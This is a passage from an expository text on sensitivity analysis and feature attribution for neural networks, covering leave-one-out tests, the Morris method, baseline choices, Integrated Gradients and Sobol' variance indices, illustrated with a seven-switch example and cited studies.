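Single removals miss $x_4$ and $x_5$, because either of them is enough to keep the OR on. Single additions miss $x_2$ and $x_3$, because the AND needs both. Together the two searches find all seven switches here in $2(n + 1)$ queries, but they can miss switches in other functions. Suppose a function outputs 1 when at least two of three switches are on. Turning one switch off when all three are on doesn't change the output, and neither does turning one on when all three are off, so both searches miss all three.

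The scores from removing each input in turn, starting with all inputs on, also add up to 1 rather than to the output, which is 3. They count the AND term twice and leave out the OR term. They also don't show that $x_1$ works alone while $x_2$ and $x_3$ work as a pair, since all three score 1. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a linguistic example of an AND in the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Hiding either word removes the idiom's meaning, so leave-one-out credits each word with the idiom's whole effect.

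Real documents often repeat a fact in the text, a table and a chart. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests 157 facts whose copies it could locate in long documents. For 41–56% of them, masking a single region suggested that the region was unnecessary, but masking every copy changed the answer. Masking random regions of the same area had a much smaller effect (3.7–10.1%), so the size of the masked area doesn't explain the result.

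This matters for methods that use the test as a safeguard. EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. When another copy of the fact supports a correct answer, the answer stays the same and EVICT withholds it by mistake. Some test sets filter out ambiguous questions, which hides the problem. One such filter, applied to 145 single-page questions, kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once.

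Adding more copies doesn't change the result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them loses no points, so all three score zero. Shapley values, which average over many subsets, would split the points equally.

Removing whole paragraphs first, then individual sentences, helps only a little. If both copies of a fact are in the same paragraph, removing it shows that the paragraph matters, but removing one sentence at a time still gives each copy a score of zero. If the copies are in different paragraphs, the paragraph test can miss both.

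### The Morris method

Since a variable's effect depends on the values of the others, one remedy is to measure it from several starting points. The statistician Max Morris published a method for doing this in 1991, intended for mathematical models that are expensive to run. It starts at a random point and changes one variable by a step $\Delta$. It leaves that variable at its new value, changes the next, and continues until every variable has changed once. Each change gives an elementary effect,

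$$E_i = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_n) - f(x)}{\Delta},$$

where $x$ is the point just before the change. The path takes $n + 1$ queries, so repeating it from $r$ random starting points takes $r(n + 1)$. Investigators typically use between 4 and 15 starting points.

The method then computes two numbers for each variable. The mean absolute effect, $\mu_i^*$, measures how much the output changes on average when the variable changes. The standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, measures how much the effect varies between starting points. If both are close to zero, the variable had little influence at any of the starting points tested. A large $\mu_i^*$ with a small $\sigma_i$ suggests that the variable has nearly the same effect everywhere, regardless of the other variables' values. A large $\sigma_i$ means either that the variable's effect is nonlinear or that it interacts with other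 variables, but $\sigma_i$ doesn't distinguish between the two or identify the other variables.

In the seven-switch example, an elementary effect is the output with a switch on minus the output with it off. Over random settings, the effect of $x_1$ is always 1, so its mean absolute effect is 1 and its standard deviation is 0. The effect of $x_2$ is 1 when $x_3$ is on and 0 otherwise, so both numbers are ½, as they are for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. Turning on $x_6$ raises the output by 1 if $x_7$ is off and lowers it by 1 if $x_7$ is on, so its mean absolute effect and standard deviation are both 1. Morris used the ordinary mean, which would be 0 for $x_6$ because the positive and negative effects cancel. Later researchers took absolute values to prevent this.

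The Morris method finds all seven switches, including the XOR pair that has no effect on averages. With 20 switches and 10 starting points, it takes 210 queries, and the chance that $x_2$ shows no effect at any starting point is one in 1,024. But it can't distinguish the AND from the OR, because their switches have the same two numbers.

Changing one input at a time also fails on the behaviour that requires 40 switches to be on. Even with ten million random starting points, it would almost certainly reveal nothing.

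For pictures and text, random starting points are also a problem because they are static or gibberish. An investigator can start from real examples instead, but a Morris path keeps every change it makes, so it soon moves away from them. Restoring each variable before changing the next avoids this and takes the same number of network evaluations. The method then amounts to averaging leave-one-out over many real inputs.

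### Choosing a baseline value

Unlike a switch, which has only one other position, a pixel can be changed to many values. A network usually can't run with a pixel missing, so the investigator has to decide what to replace it with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the choices and argue that a score means little unless researchers report which one they made.

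The simplest replacement value is zero, which in a picture usually means black. But if a photograph shows a black cat on snow, replacing the cat's black pixels with black changes nothing, so the cat seems irrelevant. Using an average value avoids this problem. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average picture is a uniform grey. But a grey patch can still add edges that weren't in the photograph.

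*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixels, to reduce the risk that the patch adds features of its own. But random pixels also have a texture, which a network might respond to. Blurring instead keeps the general colours and removes the detail, so it mainly tests whether the detail matters.

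With text, the investigator can delete a word, but this may break the grammar and shifts every later word to a new position. Qin and colleagues note that researchers commonly replace the word with a special mask token or embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word). A model that saw the mask token in training may treat it as an unknown word, but for any other model it is an unfamiliar symbol.

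Another approach is to replace a variable's value with one drawn from real data. A draw from the marginal distribution takes the value from another example chosen at random. The value is realistic, but the combination may not be, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. A draw from the conditional distribution uses only values that fit the rest of the input. This avoids impossible applicants but requires a good model of the data. For pictures, a generative network can fill a gap with plausible content. Both kinds of draw are random, so the investigator has to average over several. With $m$ draws per variable, the search takes $mn + 1$ queries.

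### Two copies of the same variable

Suppose a loan form records the same yes-or-no fact twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always agree. Half of all applicants have the value 1. The network multiplies the two inputs, so $f = x_1 x_2$. For an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, and the score of $x_1$ depends only on what replaces it.

| Replacement for $x_1$ | Average output | Score of $x_1$ |
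|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Average value, ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Marginal draw | ½ | ½ |
| Conditional draw, given $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same scores. With the conditional distribution, neither variable seems to matter, because each can be inferred from the other. Generated content can have the same effect in a picture. If a generative network replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, inferred from the body, the classifier may still output "dog", and the original face will seem unimportant.

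Now suppose the network ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$. For every real applicant, this network gives the same answer as the one that multiplies, and so does a network that ignores $x_1$ and outputs $x_2$. An investigator can tell the three apart only by trying combinations that never occur in the data, such as $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice among researchers who use Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal draws for almost every purpose, because using conditional draws confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for risk management, because marginal draws run the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The example of the duplicated variable suggests that the two sides want to measure different things. Conditional draws show how much a variable adds to the information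 in the others. An investigator who wants to know which variable the network uses needs marginal draws, because they break the link between the variables.

### Responding to the replacement itself

A grey square may lower the probability of "pomeranian" because it hides the dog's face, or because the network's training data contained nothing like a large grey square. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this concern in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* about tests that alter pixels and measure the drop in score.

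Li and Ting (2025) go further in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, calling scores built on synthetic inputs invalid. They argue that people usually want to understand a model on the kind of data it was built for, so its behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant. They accept that someone might want to study the model over the whole input space, but see few practical uses for that.

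Li and Ting's own method makes no new queries. For each variable, it measures how common the applicant's value is among examples that the network puts in the same class, and subtracts how common it is among the rest. This avoids unnatural inputs, but it can't solve the problem of the duplicated variable. The two copies have identical values throughout the data, so they get identical scores even if the network ignores one of them. Li and Ting also note that replacing the network's predictions with the true labels makes the method explain the data, with no classifier involved. The method shows which values go with an answer, and these may not be the values the network used to reach it.

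Banning unnatural inputs therefore makes the original question unanswerable in some cases. It is better to check how much the replacement itself affects the result. The random masks in *One Fact, Many Places* do this by hiding an equal area elsewhere. The Pomeranian experiment includes a similar check, since the grey square leaves the answer unchanged at most positions. The answer "tennis ball" is further evidence that the network was responding to what remained visible. If several quite different replacements give the same ranking, it is also less likely that any one of them is responsible for it.

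### Gradients

An investigator with white-box access can measure the effects of small input changes much faster. The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with $x_i$. Klimasauskas's credit-scoring method estimates each derivative with two queries, but one backward pass computes all $n$ of them.

The backward pass uses the chain rule. If a pixel changes a unit at a rate of 2, and the unit changes the output at a rate of 3, then the pixel changes the output through that unit at a rate of 6. The pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating each unit's effect on the output once and reusing it for everything that feeds into the unit. The whole pass takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for one query. By comparison, a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 input variables, so leave-one-out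 on single values would need 150,529 queries.

But a partial derivative describes only a tiny change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

A network's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. A classifier that gives one class a probability near 1 can saturate in the same way, with near-zero derivatives for the pixels that produced that probability.

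Gradients are also noisy. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump when a unit turns on or off, so two almost identical pictures may have quite different gradients. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whose output at each point is an average over nearby points. This isn't true if the method averages absolute values, as it often does. The result is cleaner partly because the smoothed function varies less sharply than the original. SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. In the example above, a little noise around $x = 2$ would still give a gradient of zero.

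### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution to saturation is to measure the gradient all the way from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. It averages each partial derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the total change in that variable:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

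Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the small changes in the output along the line gives the total change. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is too far from $f(x) - f(x')$, the sum needs more points.

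To apply the method to the seven-switch example, we need to define the function between on and off. The multilinear extension does this by treating each $x_i$ as the probability that its switch is on, independently of the others, and taking the average output:

$$f = x_1 + x_2x_3 + (x_4 + x_5 - x_4x_5) + (x_6 + x_7 - 2x_6x_7).$$

The gradient of this function exactly matches the single-removal scores when every switch is on, including the zeros for $x_4$ and $x_5$. It matches the single-addition scores when every switch is off. An ordinary gradient therefore misses the same switches as leave-one-out.

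Integrated Gradients raises all the switches together from 0 (off) to 1 (on), so they share the same value $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The derivative for $x_1$ is always 1, so its score is 1. For $x_2$ the derivative is $x_3$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages ½. For $x_4$ it is $1 - x_5$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages ½. By symmetry, $x_3$ and $x_5$ score ½ too. For $x_6$ the derivative is $1 - 2x_7$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so $x_6$ and, by symmetry, $x_7$ score 0. The scores add up to 3, as they should.

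Integrated Gradients finds the AND and OR switches in one pass along the line, but it gives the XOR switches the same score as the idle ones. These scores correctly account for the difference between all on and all off, because the XOR term is 0 at both ends. However, $x_6$ and $x_7$ still matter. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives would give them ½ each, but the scores would then add up to 4 instead of 3.

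The scores also depend on how the function behaves between on and off. If we replace $x_2x_3$ with $x_2x_3^2$, the output stays the same whenever each switch is fully on or off, but the score of $x_2$ falls to ⅓ and the score of $x_3$ rises to ⅔. Real networks have the same problem, because a photograph partly faded to black may be unlike anything in the training data.

The baseline matters as well. Sarpong and Commey take the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each variable a score of ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but with a baseline of (1, 0) it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ changes. A variable that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so the black cat again scores zero if the baseline is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output close to zero.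 They use black for pictures and an all-zero embedding for text. The all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. A later variant, Expected Gradients, averages over baselines from the training data, so a black pixel can still get a nonzero score.

Even with a fixed baseline, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

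They defend the straight line by proving that, among methods that follow a single path, only this one always gives equal scores to variables with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such proofs establish how the method divides the credit, but they don't guarantee that investigators can answer their questions from the scores. An impossibility theorem also limits what methods of this kind can reliably reveal.

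The scores can still lead investigators to discoveries they can confirm in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a particular biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically to the network, whatever they were bonded to.

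## Varying all inputs at once and dividing up the variance

The Morris method shows only that $x_6$ is influential in the seven-switch example, while variance-based sensitivity analysis can also show how much of the output's variation comes from $x_6$ and which switch it works with. The investigator draws values for all the inputs at random, measures the variance of the output, and divides that variance among the inputs and their combinations. In a network with two inputs, the first might account for 70% of the output's variance, the second for 20%, and their interaction for 10%.

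Engineers mostly use this global method on simulations of physical systems. Its standard measures are the Sobol' indices, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed around 1990.

### Splitting a function into parts

If the input variables are independent and the output has a finite variance, we can write the function as a sum with one term for every subset of variables:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots n}(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

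The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The term for one variable is the change in the average when we fix that variable, $f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_\emptyset$. The term for a pair is whatever the smaller terms leave unexplained when we fix both variables:

$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_\emptyset.$$

Larger subsets follow the same rule. If a fair coin flip sets each switch in the seven-switch example, the AND splits into a constant, two single-switch terms and a pair term:

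$$x_2x_3 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_3 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_3 - \tfrac12\right).$$

The XOR is $\tfrac12 - 2(x_6 - \tfrac12)(x_7 - \tfrac12)$, which has no single-switch terms at all.

Because the variables are independent, the terms are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The Sobol' index of a subset $u$ is its share of the total:

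$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} S_u = 1.$$

There are $2^n - 1$ of these indices, so investigators usually settle for two numbers per variable.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order index $S_i$ measures what a variable does alone. The total index $S_{T_i}$ adds up the indices of every subset that contains the variable. If $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the variables except $x_i$, then

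$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \sum_{u \ni i} S_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The first-order index of $x_i$ is the average share of the variance that would disappear if we learned only $x_i$, and the total index is the average share that would remain if we learned every input except $x_i$.

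The output of the seven-switch example has a variance of 7/8. The $x_1$ and XOR terms each contribute 1/4, and the AND and OR terms each contribute 3/16.

| Switch | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1/14 each | 1/7 each |
| $x_6$, $x_7$ | 0 | 2/7 each |
| $x_8$ to $x_n$ | 0 | 0 |

A first-order analysis misses the XOR pair completely, while the total indices rank $x_6$ and $x_7$ as high as $x_1$. The first-order indices add up to only 4/7, so the other 3/7 of the variance must come from interactions, but these indices don't show which variables interact.

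Pair indices show which inputs interact. They are 2/7 for $x_6$ with $x_7$, 1/14 for both $x_2$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$ with $x_5$, and 0 for every other pair. But the AND and the OR still look identical, because their pair terms differ only in sign and the variance doesn't depend on sign.

For the ReLU unit that outputs 1 only when 40 particular switches are on, each of those switches has a first-order index of about one in a trillion but a total index of about ½. Random sampling can't reveal either index until it finds an input that triggers the unit. If the rest of the network does something ordinary, that accounts for nearly all the variance, and even the switches' total indices are close to zero.

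### The pick-freeze estimator

The usual way to estimate the indices is called pick-freeze. The investigator draws two independent tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and one column per variable. For each variable $i$, they make another table, $C^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing column $i$ with the same column from $B$. They then run the network on every row of every table.

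Row $j$ of $A$ and row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ differ only in variable $i$, so the difference between their outputs shows the effect of changing that variable. Row $j$ of $B$ and row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ have only variable $i$ in common. If $x_i$ determined the output by itself, those two outputs would always be equal. If $\hat V$ is the variance of the outputs for $A$, the estimates are

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2, \qquad \hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(B_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2.$$

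The total index is therefore a squared version of the one-at-a-time test, averaged over random starting points.

With $n + 2$ tables of $N$ rows, the method takes $N(n + 2)$ queries. A picture 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 variables if we treat the three colour values of each pixel as one. With $N = 1{,}000$, that comes to about 50 million queries, or 14 hours at 1,000 queries a second. The first-order estimates would still be almost useless, because their errors would typically be a few hundredths, while the true indices add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.00002. Total indices are easier to estimate for unimportant variables. Changing a variable that has no effect leaves every output the same, so its estimate is exactly zero.

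Accurately estimating a sensitivity index often takes more than 10,000 queries, according to *Global sensitivity analysis using low-rank tensor approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2016). *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) used 65,536 sample points for a network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements and has only eight inputs. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. Miao and Matveev called the method practically impossible to apply to the larger networks now common in image recognition.

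They also retrained the diabetes network on glucose, body mass index, age and insulin alone. It was about 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% with all eight inputs and 69% with the other four. This supports using the ranking to identify which measurements carry information about diabetes. As with Inyang's retrained network, it is weaker evidence about which inputs matter to the original network.

### Grouping variables

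The simplest way to save queries is to vary groups of variables together. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divide a photograph into an 11-by-11 grid and fade each of the 121 cells towards a baseline value by its own random amount between 0 and 1. With $N = 32$, this takes $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ queries.

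The random variables are now the amounts of fading applied to cells of one photograph, and they are independent by construction. The indices are local because they describe only that photograph. Because many cells fade at once, the total index can show that a pair of eyes matters even if covering either eye alone barely changes the classification.

Variance doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so Fel and colleagues offer a version that gives each index a plus or minus sign, depending on whether covering the cell alone lowers or raises the score. This partly brings back the problem with redundant inputs, because if covering a cell alone doesn't change the score, the sign is zero and so is the signed index.

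The results also depend on how much of the input the investigator removes. When Fel and colleagues applied the Sobol' method to film reviews, each random mask deleted about half the words. Removing one word at a time was better at identifying the words a classifier relied on, as measured by how far its score fell when they deleted the highest-ranked words. The Sobol' method roughly matched it once they changed the masks to delete far fewer words. They think the original masks too often removed the words that supported the classification.

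Grouping assumes that we don't need to distinguish between the members of a group. It can reveal an interaction that the first-order indices of single variables miss, because a group's first-order index includes interactions among its members. In the seven-switch example, the group containing $x_6$ and $x_7$ has a first-order index of 2/7. If we group $x_6$ with $x_8$ instead, the index is 0, and $x_6$ still appears to have no effect. Total indices for groups are safer, because if a group's total index is zero, none of its variables contributes to the variance.

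### Surrogate models and compressed tables

The investigator can also use the queries to fit a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the network, and calculate the indices from that. In a polynomial chaos expansion, the surrogate is a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distribution. The investigator can then calculate its Sobol' indices without further queries by squaring the weights, adding up the squares for each subset of variables, and dividing each sum by the total for all subsets.

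This works if a manageable number of polynomials can describe the network. With 50,176 variables, there are about 1.26 billion terms of degree two or less. Konakli and Sudret instead use a sum of a few products, where each factor in a product depends on only one variable. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of variables. If each factor is a quadratic, one product over all 50,176 variables has about 150,000 unknowns. The total stays small only if a sum of a few such products is close to the network.

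In *Sobol Tensor Trains for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola (2017) compress the whole table of outputs into a tensor train, which stores a small matrix for each value of each variable. Multiplying one matrix per variable gives the output for that combination of values. In the seven-switch example, the matrices don't need to be larger than 3 by 3. With 20 switches, matrices of that size hold at most 360 numbers, instead of the 1,048,576 in the full table.

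From this, the researchers build a second tensor train that holds all $2^n - 1$ Sobol' indices. An investigator can search it for the largest interactions, or find the total variance from interactions up to a given size, without listing every index.

The saving relies on low rank, which keeps the matrices small. Functions that add or multiply separate effects of each variable have very low rank. The rank also depends on the order of the variables. If a function contains many interacting pairs and the order splits every pair between the first and second halves, the matrices have to grow with the number of pairs.

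Ballester-Ripoll and colleagues stress that the indices are only as accurate as the surrogate. An investigator can test a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the network's on new random inputs, but this measures average error, so a surrogate that ignored the 40-switch condition would almost certainly pass.

### Effective dimension

These shortcuts are most likely to work when large interactions contribute little to the variance. The mean dimension measures this by averaging the number of variables in each subset, weighted by the subset's share of the variance:

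$$\nu = \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} |u| \, S_u = \sum_{i=1}^n S_{T_i}.$$

The second form is useful because it needs only $n$ total indices. The mean dimension is 1 for a function that just adds up separate effects, 10/7 for the seven-switch example, $k$ for a parity of $k$ switches, and about 20 for the 40-switch condition.

In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) measured the mean dimension for a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The mean dimension of the scores was between 1.35 and 1.92 for all 13 input distributions tested. At 1.35, at least 65% of the variance must come from pixels acting separately. Even at 1.92, less than 1% can come from interactions among 100 or more pixels.

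The probabilities were more complicated, with a mean dimension that ranged from about 2.8 to 36 when the researchers drew pixel values from real digits. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products can contain large interactions. The same network can therefore look simple or complicated depending on whether one analyzes its scores or its probabilities.

For random static, the estimated mean dimension of the probability of a "1" was 936 or 4,109, depending on the type of static. Both are impossible, since the mean dimension can't exceed the number of pixels, which is 784. Hoyt and Owen point out that this probability hardly varied on static, and the estimate divides by its variance.

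Measuring the mean dimension also took about 785 million queries, because the researchers used at least a million starting points for each distribution and changed every pixel once from each. Investigators therefore usually assume a low mean dimension to save queries, as sparse Fourier methods do when they search for a few important interactions.

### Estimating indices from existing samples

Pick-freeze also requires the investigator to choose the inputs. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), Portone, Debusschere and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States develop a method that can use any random sample of inputs and outputs.

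Their given-data estimator sorts the samples into $M$ bins by the value of one variable and measures how much the output still varies within each bin. If bin $k$ contains a fraction $P_k$ of the samples and its outputs have variance $s_k^2$, the estimated first-order index is

$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{M} P_k s_k^2}{\hat V},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of all the outputs. In the seven-switch example, each variable needs only two bins, "on" and "off". Sorting by $x_1$ leaves a variance of 5/8 in each bin, so its index is $1 - \frac{5/8}{7/8} = 2/7$. Sorting by $x_6$ leaves the full 7/8 in each bin, so its index is 0.

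The investigator can sort the same samples again for each remaining variable, so the method takes $N$ queries however many variables there are. But each additional variable requires another sort and adds another chance of mistaking noise for an effect.

The samples can also be too large to hold in memory. For a network with 174,128 variables, 10,000 samples take up about 13 gigabytes. Portone and colleagues therefore process the samples in batches. They choose the edges of the bins from a small initial sample, then keep only the number of outputs in each bin, their mean, and the sum of their squared distances from the mean. Suppose a bin has $a$ old outputs and $b$ new ones, with sums of squares $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and means that differ by $\delta$. The combined sum is

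$$Q = Q_1 + Q_2 + \frac{ab}{a+b}\,\delta^2.$$

After this update, the computer can discard the batch. The size of the initial sample doesn't seem to affect the result much, since starting with as few as two samples per bin gave about the same accuracy as starting with many more.

### Bias from the bins

A continuous variable still varies within each bin, and the estimator counts any resulting change in the output as an effect of other variables, which makes the estimated index too low. Earlier versions of the method used equiprobable bins, which each hold the same number of samples, so the outermost bins of a bell-shaped distribution had to be very wide.

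Portone and colleagues tested a function that contains the square of a normally distributed variable. With 50 equiprobable bins, the estimate was still clearly too low after 100,000 samples, because the square changes fastest at the extremes, where these bins are widest. Bins of equal width worked better because the outermost ones contained few samples and so had little weight.

The best choice of bins depends on where the output changes fastest, so bins of equal width aren't always better. Narrower bins reduce the bias but contain fewer samples, which makes their variances noisier.

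### Separating small effects from noise

Portone and colleagues also tested a function with 1,000 variables whose first-order indices add up to 0.35. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates added up to 4.37, although the true first-order indices of any function of independent variables add up to at most 1. Most of the true indices were close to zero, and noise made some estimates slightly positive and others slightly negative. Discarding the negative estimates, as investigators commonly do, meant that hundreds of small positive errors added up.

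Their screening rule uses the negative estimates to measure the noise. A true Sobol' index can't be negative, so these estimates mostly come from variables whose indices are zero or nearly zero. The researchers add a positive copy of each negative estimate and calculate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the combined set. They keep only the variables with estimates above $4\sigma$. More samples make the rule more reliable, because the noise for a variable with a true index of zero shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the true indices of the other variables stay the same.

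| Samples | Sum of all positive estimates | Sum of estimates above $4\sigma$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 4.37 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The rule removes most of the noise but also removes real effects. Even with 100,000 samples, the retained indices add up to 0.29 instead of 0.35. The rule is also less reliable when rare extreme outputs dominate the variance, so the researchers recommend checking for these first.

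### What counted as an input

Portone and colleagues treated the weights of two networks, rather than the pixels, as the inputs to vary. One network has more than 10,000 weights and the other more than 170,000. They study analog hardware, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of physical devices. Programming a conductance is imprecise, and greater precision takes more energy, so they wanted to know which weights most need to be precise. They simulated many copies of each network with random programming errors and ran every copy on the same images.

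The first network detects bright spots in synthetic satellite pictures and has 10,696 weights. The output was the average predicted brightness over 5,000 pictures. The screening rule, applied to 50,000 random copies, kept 209 weights, whose estimated indices added up to 0.96. Eight of the ten weights with the largest indices were in the first layer.

The second network sorts small photographs into ten classes and has 174,128 weights. The output was its accuracy on 1,000 photographs. The programming errors lowered this accuracy from 88.9% to about 68% on average. From 750,000 random copies, the rule kept 1,205 weights, or 0.7% of the total, and their indices added up to 0.28. Of these weights, 768 were in the second layer, and their indices added up to 0.24.

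The researchers think interactions probably explain much of the remaining 72%. But the rule discarded about 173,000 weights, and if each had a true index of four millionths, a tenth of the cutoff, together they would account for nearly all of it. The retained indices alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also hadn't yet tested whether programming the selected weights more precisely reduces the variation as much as the indices suggest.

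Each sample also involved running a network on an entire set of pictures, so the first analysis took 250 million queries and the second took 750 million. Pick-freeze would have taken about 174 billion queries for the second network with $N = 1{,}000$. The researchers couldn't have used it anyway, because they couldn't set the conductances to chosen values.

An investigator could apply the method to pixels in the same way, but it would still give only first-order indices. In the seven-switch example, more samples would only make it clearer that the indices of $x_6$ and $x_7$ are zero. The investigator could estimate pair indices by sorting on two variables at once, but 174,128 variables form about 15 billion pairs. Estimating a total index directly would require sorting on all the other variables together, which for $n$ switches means $2^{n-1}$ bins, and nearly all of them would be empty.

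### Inputs that depend on each other

These percentages assume that the variables are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Hoyt and Owen had to draw each pixel separately to satisfy the assumption, and they acknowledge that real images occupy only a very small part of the input space. With real photographs, the decomposition is no longer unique, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that a Sobol' index no longer represents a percentage of the variance.

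Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both variables have the same bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of 0.8. Learning either one reveals much about the other, so each first-order index is 0.9. Once we know one, the other adds little, so each total index is only 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns of both problems.

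One way to handle dependent inputs is to change the decomposition, as *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) does. Hoyt and Owen say that such decompositions need assumptions about the input distribution that are unrealistic for their digit data.

Another approach is to use Shapley effects, which add the variables one at a time and average each variable's contribution to the explained variance over every possible order. According to *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, even when the inputs are dependent. In the example above, each variable has a Shapley effect of ½. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) shows that a surrogate model can keep the amount of computation needed to estimate them reasonable.

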